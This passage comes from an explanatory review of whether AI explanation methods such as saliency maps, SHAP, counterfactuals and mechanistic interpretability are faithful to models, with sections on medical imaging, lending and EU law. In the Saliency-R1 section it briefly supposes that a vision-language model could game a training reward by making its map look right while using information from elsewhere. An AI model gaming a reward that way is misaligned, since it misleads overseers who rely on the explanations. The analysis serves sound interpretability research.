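They then compared eight methods and random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using five datasets. All eight methods now beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models. The comprehensiveness results were weaker, and on one of the models the methods ranged from 0.490 to 0.520 while random scores averaged 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model depends on the surrounding words or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

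Even on the corrected test, several methods had comprehensiveness scores above 2 for one model on a set of yes-or-no questions. This means that removing the marked words shifted the prediction more than twice as far as blanking the whole text. Lost evidence alone can hardly explain a shift that large. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average for this model only because of that dataset.

A saliency map that marks only a few words may also get a high removal score. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the words Integrated Gradients ranks highest in hateful posts greatly reduces a model's accuracy. But it also reports that the method tends to mark a few openly toxic words and miss the context that gives other words their meaning.

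### Turning up a feature inside the model

Words may be the wrong unit for an explanation, because a model combines them into more abstract information in its later layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers hope each stands for a single concept.

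Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can identify the features that matter. They trained a probe to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They then used SHAP to explain the probe's predictions.

To measure causal effects, they used steering, which means adding a set amount to one feature's activation and letting the rest of the model run:

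new aᵢ = aᵢ + αᵢ

The effect is the resulting change in how much more likely "wonderful" is than "awful" as GPT-2's next word. They measured the effects of 116 features and compared them with the features' average attribution scores over 2,000 reviews. The table gives rank correlations, first ignoring the signs and then including them.

| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
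| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, small neural network as probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP is therefore moderately informative about how much a feature matters, but the correlations for direction are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed attribute part of the problem to averaging. The formula for the linear probe shows how this could happen. If wⱼ is the probe's weight for feature j, its average SHAP score is

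scoreⱼ = wⱼ · (average activation in the test reviews − average activation in the background reviews)

Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in a feature's average activation should be close to zero and could easily have either sign. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.30 in the test reviews and 0.31 in the background. Its score is −0.02, even though increasing the feature raises the probe's score for positive sentiment. The size of the score is still somewhat informative, because features with large weights and variable activations tend to get scores further from zero. The weights don't depend on this random difference, which helps explain why they better predict the direction of a feature's effect.

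So the result is mainly evidence against averaging signed scores. When Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero in single reviews, SHAP's correlation with direction was positive but weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Another reason for the weak results is that SHAP explained the probe, while the effects came from GPT-2, which may use the same features differently.

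They also edited 100 sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, the figure was 52 per cent, hardly better than chance. Saliency maps for images were similarly poor at marking the place where a watermark was missing.

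SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another on the neural network probe much better than they agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The study covers one layer of one small, old model, so it doesn't show how well SHAP would work on the sparse autoencoders that researchers have since built for much larger models.

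### Pictures and text together

Vision-language models take both images and text, and divide each image into patches that they process much like words. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven saliency methods on one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 images per dataset. The score is the probability the model still assigns to its original response, scaled so that the full image scores 100 and a blank image scores 0.

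On a set of captioned photographs, removing the top 5 per cent of the pixels reduced the score to 86 for Grad-CAM, 84 for raw attention weights and 71 for the researchers' own method. Inserting the top 30 per cent gave scores of 28, 16 and 45 respectively. The differences are large, but the comparison doesn't include a random ranking or a second way of removing pixels, both of which made a great difference in earlier tests.

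Gong and colleagues' method adds up what each image patch contributes directly to the next word through the model's attention layers. It ignores indirect contributions, such as information that passes through another patch first. They accept that the maps may therefore be less faithful than those of slower methods, but they needed a method fast enough to use in training.

They trained the model with a reward for having more of its map fall inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. They report that this improved the model's accuracy and made its reasoning more faithful. The accuracy gain is useful, but overlap with the boxes measures the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. A model could also earn the reward by shifting its direct contributions into the box while information from elsewhere continued to reach the answer indirectly. Covering the area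 outside the box and checking whether the answer changes would test this without relying on the map.

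## Must an explanation match the model's inner workings?

An explanation can be faithful to a network's function, meaning the output it gives for each input, or to its mechanism, meaning the steps by which it computes that output. For example, running a model on an edited film review tests a claim about its function, while changing a feature's activation inside GPT-2 tests a claim about its mechanism. Researchers use "faithful" for both, which causes some of their disagreements.

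### Two networks for one function

The earlier example, min(1, x₁ + x₂), shows the difference. These two networks both compute it for non-negative inputs but, as before, get different guided backpropagation maps:

Network A: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Network B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network A has one hidden unit, which computes how far the sum of the two inputs falls short of 1, and the network subtracts this shortfall from 1. Network B has one hidden unit for the sum and another for its excess over 1, and it subtracts the excess from the sum. At (1, 1), both networks output 1, but A computes it as 1 − 0 and B as 2 − 1.

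A method that depends only on the function must explain both networks in the same way. This is true of the gradient map, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and the nearest counterfactual. Guided backpropagation also uses the signals inside the network, and at (1, 1) these differ:

| | A: shortfall unit | B: sum unit | B: excess unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Backward signal | −1 | 1 | −1 |
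| Contribution to the gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Contribution to guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions to the gradient add up to (0, 0) for both networks. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal at the excess unit, so its contributions add up to (1, 1) for B.

A method can depend on a network's inner workings without describing them well. Guided backpropagation is an example, because its map for network A stays blank even where A's hidden unit is active.

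### A rule against looking inside

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks get identical attributions if they give equal outputs for all inputs, an axiom they call implementation invariance. They argue that an attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to how the network is built. Training can also produce different weights for the same function, depending on the initial weights, and they don't want the explanation to depend on where training started.

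They give two networks for which DeepLIFT breaks the rule:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks subtract 1 at different stages. This difference could affect the output only when x₁ is below 1, but both networks output 0 in that case. At the input (3, 1), both output 1.

DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline, here (0, 0). In f, the last unit's input rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1, which gives scores of (1.5, −0.5). In g, the first ReLU reduces the contribution of x₁ to 2 and the last unit leaves its input unchanged, so the scores are (2, −1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

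Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom, and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that don't. Whether LRP satisfies it depends on the version, since the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input in the usual ReLU networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) builds the axiom into its definition of an attribution, but notes that a method could also take the implementation into account.

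Lyu and colleagues deny that a faithful method must satisfy the axiom. This requirement would hold only if networks with the same outputs always reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg had listed this among the unstated assumptions behind tests of faithfulness and left open whether it was true. Lyu and colleagues think it is false, because sorting algorithms can work differently and still return the same lists.

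The axiom is reasonable for explanations of the function but not of the mechanism. Regardless of the axiom, a saliency map is poorly suited to explaining the mechanism. For networks A and B, the map consists of two numbers, one for each input, so it cannot represent a shortfall or an excess.

### Matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the two kinds of faithfulness behavioural and explanatory. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer. "Subtract the shortfall from 1" is behaviourally faithful to both A and B, but explanatorily faithful only to A.

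Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask for more than matching values. Their account also requires the explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the network's internal state. If L is the network and H is the simpler algorithm that supposedly describes it, then

τ( result of L after change i ) = result of H after change ω(i)

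where ω translates a change inside the network into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's terms. For example, if we hold the excess unit of network B at 0, its output at (1, 1) rises from 1 to 2. The algorithm "subtract the excess from the sum" predicts exactly that. Network A has no such unit to change.

An explanation can match a model's inner workings and still leave out a lot. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares its first two inputs, compares its last two, and then checks whether the two comparisons had the same result. A small ReLU network implements this circuit, even though one of the network's two hidden layers corresponds to nothing in the circuit. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) uses the term "mechanism sketches" for accounts that deliberately omit structural details.

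Deciding which translations to allow is harder. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that compares the first two inputs, then works out the final answer directly from all four without separately comparing the last two. But the first comparison and the final answer together determine what comparing the last two would have shown, so a one-to-one recoding turns the second circuit into the first. If any recoding is acceptable, the same system implements both algorithms, and Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules may permit too many claims about what a system represents. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, conversely, many different circuits can fit one interpretation, so it compares interpretations by the families of circuits that fit them.

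Researchers have also tested claims about mechanisms in large language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the Texas feature to reach its answer, because the answer could have stayed the same after the replacement.

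It also took a lot of human work for each prompt. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original. Researchers judge such a substitute by its outputs, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Šekrst and Geld accept that the test is still partly independent of the substitute, because the researchers observed the effect in the original model.

Šekrst and Geld mainly criticise a less demanding method, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a model describes an internal activation in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Šekrst and Geld object that a description may contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. An explanation derived from a model's internal activations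 can therefore still be unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

### Must explanations be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it agreed with the model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Users can't trust an explanation that is wrong 10 per cent of the time if they can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly.

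The argument treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. That fairly describes LIME, which fits a simple linear model, but not a counterfactual, which can be incomplete without being wrong. If a lender's model would approve an applicant if they earned £45,000, then saying so is true, even though that statement is far too little to replace the model.

Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations may leave out too much to make sense. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

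An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different information. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again, and both are correlated with race in the data. An imitation that uses race might make almost the same predictions, and people would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

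This error concerns the model's outputs as well as its mechanism. If only a person's race changes, the imitation's prediction changes but the model's does not, even though the two agree on everyone in the data. Someone who could run the model on altered records could therefore find the error without examining its inner workings.

Rudin denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data are tables with meaningful columns, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. This is a strong case for simple models where they work, but it is weaker for photographs, where Rudin accepts that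 deep learning has brought major gains and proposes building some interpretability into the networks.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, which some researchers took to be a built-in explanation. Attention weights are part of the model's mechanism, but researchers still disagree about whether they explain a prediction.

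*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces the dispute over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. In one example, a network had to predict where Sandra was from a text stating that John and Sandra had each travelled to the garden. Its attention was highest on the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. When Jain and Wallace moved that attention to the sentence about John, the output hardly changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that altering the weights separately for each text didn't show that any single trained network would behave this way. They trained one to do so, but its attention weights stayed closer to the original ones than Jain and Wallace's altered weights had. In their view, attention weights are not the one true explanation of a prediction, but the earlier experiments had not shown that the weights explain nothing.

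### When a simplification deceives

Science relies on models known to be false, such as the ideal gas law, which treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended feature attribution methods as similar idealisations, which simplify a complicated system to highlight the features that make a difference. If he is right, Rudin's argument is not enough, because an explanation's errors might all be ones that don't matter.

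Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when this defence works. Some simplifications mislead. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption made the calculations easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The gas law satisfies this rule at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions between particles have almost no effect.

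Sullivan turns the rule into possible tests for an explanation e of a model b:

map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x

elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant

Here X − Y is the input without the features in Y. A weaker version of either test requires only that its condition hold with a high enough probability.

The map test requires an explanation that makes its own predictions, and an imitation that uses race could come close to passing it on real data. The elimination test checks the features that an explanation marks as irrelevant. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the gradient map marks both inputs as irrelevant, but removing both changes the output, so the map fails. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) passes automatically because it marks neither input as irrelevant. Explanations that mention only x₁ or only x₂ also pass. The test can therefore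 rule out a bad explanation, but it doesn't determine which of several good ones to give.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test. Experiments that remove the least important pixels first come close, but their results depend on what replaces those pixels. For the map test, Sullivan cites a study in which the best method reached only about 85 per cent agreement with the model. Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all run a considerable risk of distorting things that matter. This assessment is qualitative and relies partly on deliberate manipulation, so it doesn't show how often ordinary explanations fail.

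The comparison with physics is also weak because physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working, while users of a SHAP explanation seldom know when the explanation fails. People who use the gas law also generally know which of its assumptions are false, as Sullivan points out, but many people who receive an explanation of a model's decision know little about machine learning. Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that a combination of technical limits, human biases and organisations' priorities can make explanations deceptive without anyone intending it.

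One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several imperfect methods together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of molecules. This approach needs a rule for what to do when the methods conflict, and Sullivan doubts that it would suit people outside engineering and auditing. Even when the methods agree, they may share faults, as the GPT-2 experiment suggested.

### The question decides

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that every explanation will go wrong on some inputs. But because they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, they ask when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. How faithful it needs to be depends on what the explanation is for.

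Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better one, all without describing the model's internal logic. Their counterfactuals follow an idea from the theory of knowledge that a fact explains a person's belief if the person would not hold that belief were the fact different. For example, someone might believe a stranger is trustworthy because the stranger is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even if it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual can be true of a lender's model regardless of what causes people to default.

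Their claim is convincing for the third purpose and often for the second, but too strong for the first. The two banks that checked Alice's gender and credit in different orders have the same counterfactuals but refused her for different reasons. To understand either refusal fully, she would need to know the order of the checks.

Sullivan adds that understanding and recourse can need different simplifications. Useful advice may leave out the main reason for a decision, for instance because the person can't change it, as long as the lender doesn't present the advice as the reason. But advice has to reflect how the world works, including whether a new job would change both income and length of employment. An explanation of the model can leave out that connection if the model doesn't use it.

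Chaszczewicz doubts that any current method gives reliable explanations for every task, since even the results of the weight test depend on the task. It is therefore better to decide first what question the explanation should answer, and then what it has to match.

| Question | What the explanation has to match | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Would a higher income have changed this decision? | The function at one other input | Run the model on that input |
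| Does the network rely on a hospital's tag? | The function with and without the tag | Add and remove the tag |
| Did the model identify Texas before answering "Austin"? | The mechanism | Change the internal state |

Knowing the mechanism can also help answer questions about the function, because nobody can test every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the main aim of explaining a network is to understand how it generalises to unseen data. Networks A and B agree on every non-negative input, so no test on such inputs could tell them apart. But at (−1, 0), A returns −1 and B returns 0. Someone who knew the steps each network computes could have calculated this difference without testing that input.

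## What does unfaithfulness mean for medicine, lending and the law?

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to locate disease in a scan, although the methods weren't designed for this. A network trained to recognise pneumonia returns a single probability, and the map seems to add the location without extra work. But a map that doesn't match a radiologist's markings can still be faithful to the network.

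### Chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods against experts' markings and against the networks themselves in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, another common image network, on two public collections of chest X-rays. Experts had outlined each pneumothorax (a pocket of air around the lung) in one collection and drawn boxes around areas of pneumonia in the other.

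Arun and colleagues measured how well the maps matched the experts' markings by treating each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the marked area. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked pixel scores higher than every unmarked pixel. A random map would get a very low value because the marked areas are small. They also averaged all the experts' markings from the training and validation images and used the result as the "map" for every patient.

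| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image. For pneumonia, the average picture beat the other seven methods, although it depends on neither the patient's X-ray nor the network.

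The weight test checked whether a saliency method's maps depend on the network's weights. A method passed if randomizing all of Inception v3's weights made the method's map less similar to the original map than the maps of two different X-rays typically are to each other.

| Method | Matched experts better than the average picture | Passed weight test, pneumothorax | Passed weight test, pneumonia |
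|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, smoothed Integrated Gradients | no | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | no | no | no |

XRAI, the method that best matched the experts, failed the weight test on both collections. Failing this version of the test means only that the map from the randomized network looked more like the original than another patient's map would. XRAI's maps must have changed with the network's weights, because they located both diseases significantly better with a trained network than with a random one. This contradicts Arun and colleagues' conclusion that the maps do not vary with the weights.

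For pneumonia, four of the eight methods located the disease no better with a trained network than with a random one, and two of them did worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the maps to find pneumonia, but it doesn't prove that the maps misrepresent the network. As Arun and colleagues point out, a chest tube suggests that a patient has a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. The study can't show how often the networks relied on such features. Either way, anyone who needs the location can follow the study's advice and train a network to find it.

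Saliency maps also differed between two copies of Inception v3 trained separately on the same data. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps for pneumothorax had an average similarity of 0.64 with XRAI and 0.18 with SmoothGrad. The maps may differ because the networks really do, but a doctor might still see a different explanation for the same scan after a software update.

### What newer medical studies add

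The difference between matching experts and matching the model also appears in a 2026 study of lymph node tissue in the journal *Diagnostics*, which Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises. Eduardo Costa da Silva's team compared four methods on three networks, using 2,847 annotations by pathologists. GradCAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, while SHAP did best on a test that removed parts of the image. A comparison of four methods on one dataset can't establish Yesil Science's conclusion that developers can't have both qualities in one tool. The result for SHAP may also depend on how the researchers removed those parts, as it did in the breast MRI study.

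Some studies report only how well saliency maps match the disease. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that classifies three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none accurately marked the lesion's core. A radiologist would have little use for such maps, whether or not they are faithful to the network.

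Plausible saliency maps are weak evidence of what a network uses, even when different methods agree, but other researchers treat them as proof. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* presents GradCAM++ and Integrated Gradients maps that highlight tumour cells and the boundaries of their nuclei, and calls them "convergent, human-auditable evidence" that the model attends to structures relevant to the diagnosis. Altering the nuclei and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test.

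Maps can still help researchers look for shortcuts, which are spurious features that a network uses in place of signs of disease. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites a warning by DeGrave and colleagues that testing a model on data from other hospitals is not enough, and that researchers should also examine what it relies on. The gradient maps in the KAIZEN study suggested that its network responded to hazy patches and nodules in the lungs but not to fluid around them. The maps alone don't establish that the network ignores fluid, but a radiologist could use them to decide which scans to edit or collect for a further test.

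Bender and colleagues' experiment with tissue samples from two hospitals is stronger evidence that an explanation can reveal a shortcut in a medical model. However, they had deliberately introduced the shortcut, and their attempt to correct it was only modestly successful.

Some uses of saliency maps don't require knowing whether the maps are faithful. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes a method that produces a separate map for each lesion a network finds in a brain scan. It reports that Spagnolo and colleagues used features of such maps to improve lesion detection and increase the share of detections that were correct. Those improvements can be measured on new scans, and they show that the maps contain useful information, but not that a doctor can read a map as the network's reason for identifying a lesion.

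### When the ideal map doesn't help

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether saliency maps help people with machine learning experience. Each participant did one of two tasks with small image networks meant to detect buses and trains.

In the first task, participants had to choose which of two networks was more likely to classify a picture correctly. One network had been trained on correctly labelled pictures, and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as buses and trains. In the second task, they had to predict whether a network would change its answer after part of the picture was blurred.

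Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Others saw ideal maps, which the researchers drew so that most pictures with the same correct answer had the same pattern of highlighting. Each group saw the maps either with the 32 training examples only or with both the training examples and the test questions.

| Maps | First task: correct answers | Second task: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
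| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Ideal, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall to 48.9 per cent comes closest to significance, and SmoothGrad may have made people worse at choosing a network. The margins of error are around 10 percentage points, and the figures are consistent with only about six people in each group, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

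Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but their figures support this only for the ideal maps in the first task. In that task, 42 per cent of people with ideal maps mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 17 per cent of those without maps and 13 per cent of those with real ones. In the second task, 83 per cent of people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a negative prediction, compared with 13 per cent of those with real maps and 33 per cent of those with ideal ones. People who saw maps with every question tended to interpret each map separately, which may have distracted them from this simple pattern.

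The ideal maps showed the correct answer to the user's question instead of the network's reasons, so they were not strictly faithful. But a faithful map would usually help the user less. If people struggle to use a map designed to show them the answer, faithfulness alone is unlikely to make a map useful.

Arun and colleagues cite one study in which saliency maps gave clinicians no benefit beyond the network's prediction. In another, eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, but this is evidence only that its maps look plausible.

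### What a refused borrower learns

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare these "principal reasons" with counterfactuals. As they described the rules then, a lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, and in practice gives no more than four. In effect, the law requires faithful explanations, but it doesn't define a principal reason precisely.

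The official guidance suggests two ways to find the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose that a lender requires 100 points:

| | Income | Length of employment | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
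| Average of applicants who just passed | 35 | 20 | 47 | 102 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 18 | 52 | 115 |

The same decision has several true explanations. In the first comparison, the main reason is length of employment, where the applicant is 10 points below average. In the second, it is income, where the gap is 15 points. A counterfactual could add the missing 10 points to any of the three factors, even credit history, where the applicant did better than people who just passed.

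Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a justification for the decision and counterfactuals as advice for the next application. Applicants who receive only counterfactuals may never learn which factors counted most against them. They may not learn what to change from principal reasons alone, since a notice can list "length of residence" without indicating whether it was too short.

The advice is useful only if several assumptions hold. One is that a person can change the feature without changing the others. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. Someone who earns $49,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 55, so a valid counterfactual is an income $5,000 higher. But if they get the extra $5,000 by moving to a new job, their years in the job reset to zero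 and their score falls to 54. They could instead reach 60 by staying another year and getting a raise of only $3,000.

A search for the nearest counterfactual also needs a common scale for income and years of employment. The spread of each feature in the training data provides one, but it doesn't measure how hard a change is for a particular person. Waiting six months may be much easier than earning more for one applicant, but impossible for another who needs the loan now. Following the advice can also affect other parts of a person's life that the lender's model doesn't include.

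Barocas and colleagues point out that such advice assumes a stable model with only two outcomes that is also monotonic, meaning that improving a feature never hurts. If the lender retrains the model before the person applies again, the old advice may no longer work. If the model isn't monotonic, someone told to earn $5,000 more could earn $8,000 more and still be refused. In both cases the original counterfactual is still faithful, since it was true of the model that made the decision, but it doesn't guarantee that a later application will succeed.

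One person may have many valid counterfactuals, so the lender also has to choose which to disclose. Barocas and colleagues worry that it could choose the one that suits its own interests. To choose well for the applicant, it would need to collect more information about their life, which would reduce their privacy. Giving people many explanations would leave more of the choice to them but would eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Researchers have also built models that behave unfairly but whose explanations look fair.

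Rudin's alternative, a model simple enough for people to understand directly, would make the stated reasons easier to check, though the applicant would still need advice that works in real life.

### An explanation that contradicted the score

The EU's Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), considered a case in which an explanation did not seem to match the decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

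An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not given CK enough information. The Vienna court that had to enforce this ruling saw clear signs that the firm's account did not match the facts. It asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required.

The Court of Justice held that a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and make clear which of their personal data the system used. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. If CK's real assessment differed from the one she was sent, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

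The words "actually applied" matter most for faithfulness. They seem to rule out an explanation based on a simpler model that gives similar scores for different reasons. But the Court did not say how closely an explanation has to follow the model's inner workings, and it requires explanations to be brief, so they must leave out some detail.

The Court does accept what-if information, within limits. It said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". This supports Wachter and colleagues' proposal, but the Court did not rule that any valid counterfactual is enough. A single counterfactual mentions only the features that change, so it may not tell the person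 which data the system used. Companies could also give the same what-if information while applying different procedures, like the two banks in Alice's case.

The Vienna court also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was accurate. Its expert had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It confirmed that people can check whether the personal data held about them is correct, but did not set out a test for whether an explanation matches the model.

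A company also cannot refuse to explain just because the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This could let an independent body compare the explanation with the real scoring process, although the Court describes that body's task as balancing rights, not testing faithfulness. If the body could run the model, it could easily test a what-if statement by entering the changed data.

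### Article 86 and its start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention saliency maps, counterfactuals or any test of faithfulness.

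This right applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used for credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not to safety components of critical infrastructure. Medical devices are covered in Annex I instead, so a patient whose X-ray is read by an ordinary diagnostic network would not normally have this right.

The start date of the right in Article 86 is not entirely clear. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, Article 86 has no date of its own, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates but doesn't explain how they affect Article 86. On the wording alone, the right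 already applies, but a lender could argue that no credit scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. This right covers the logic and risks of the processing, and borrowers can also ask for a person to review the decision.
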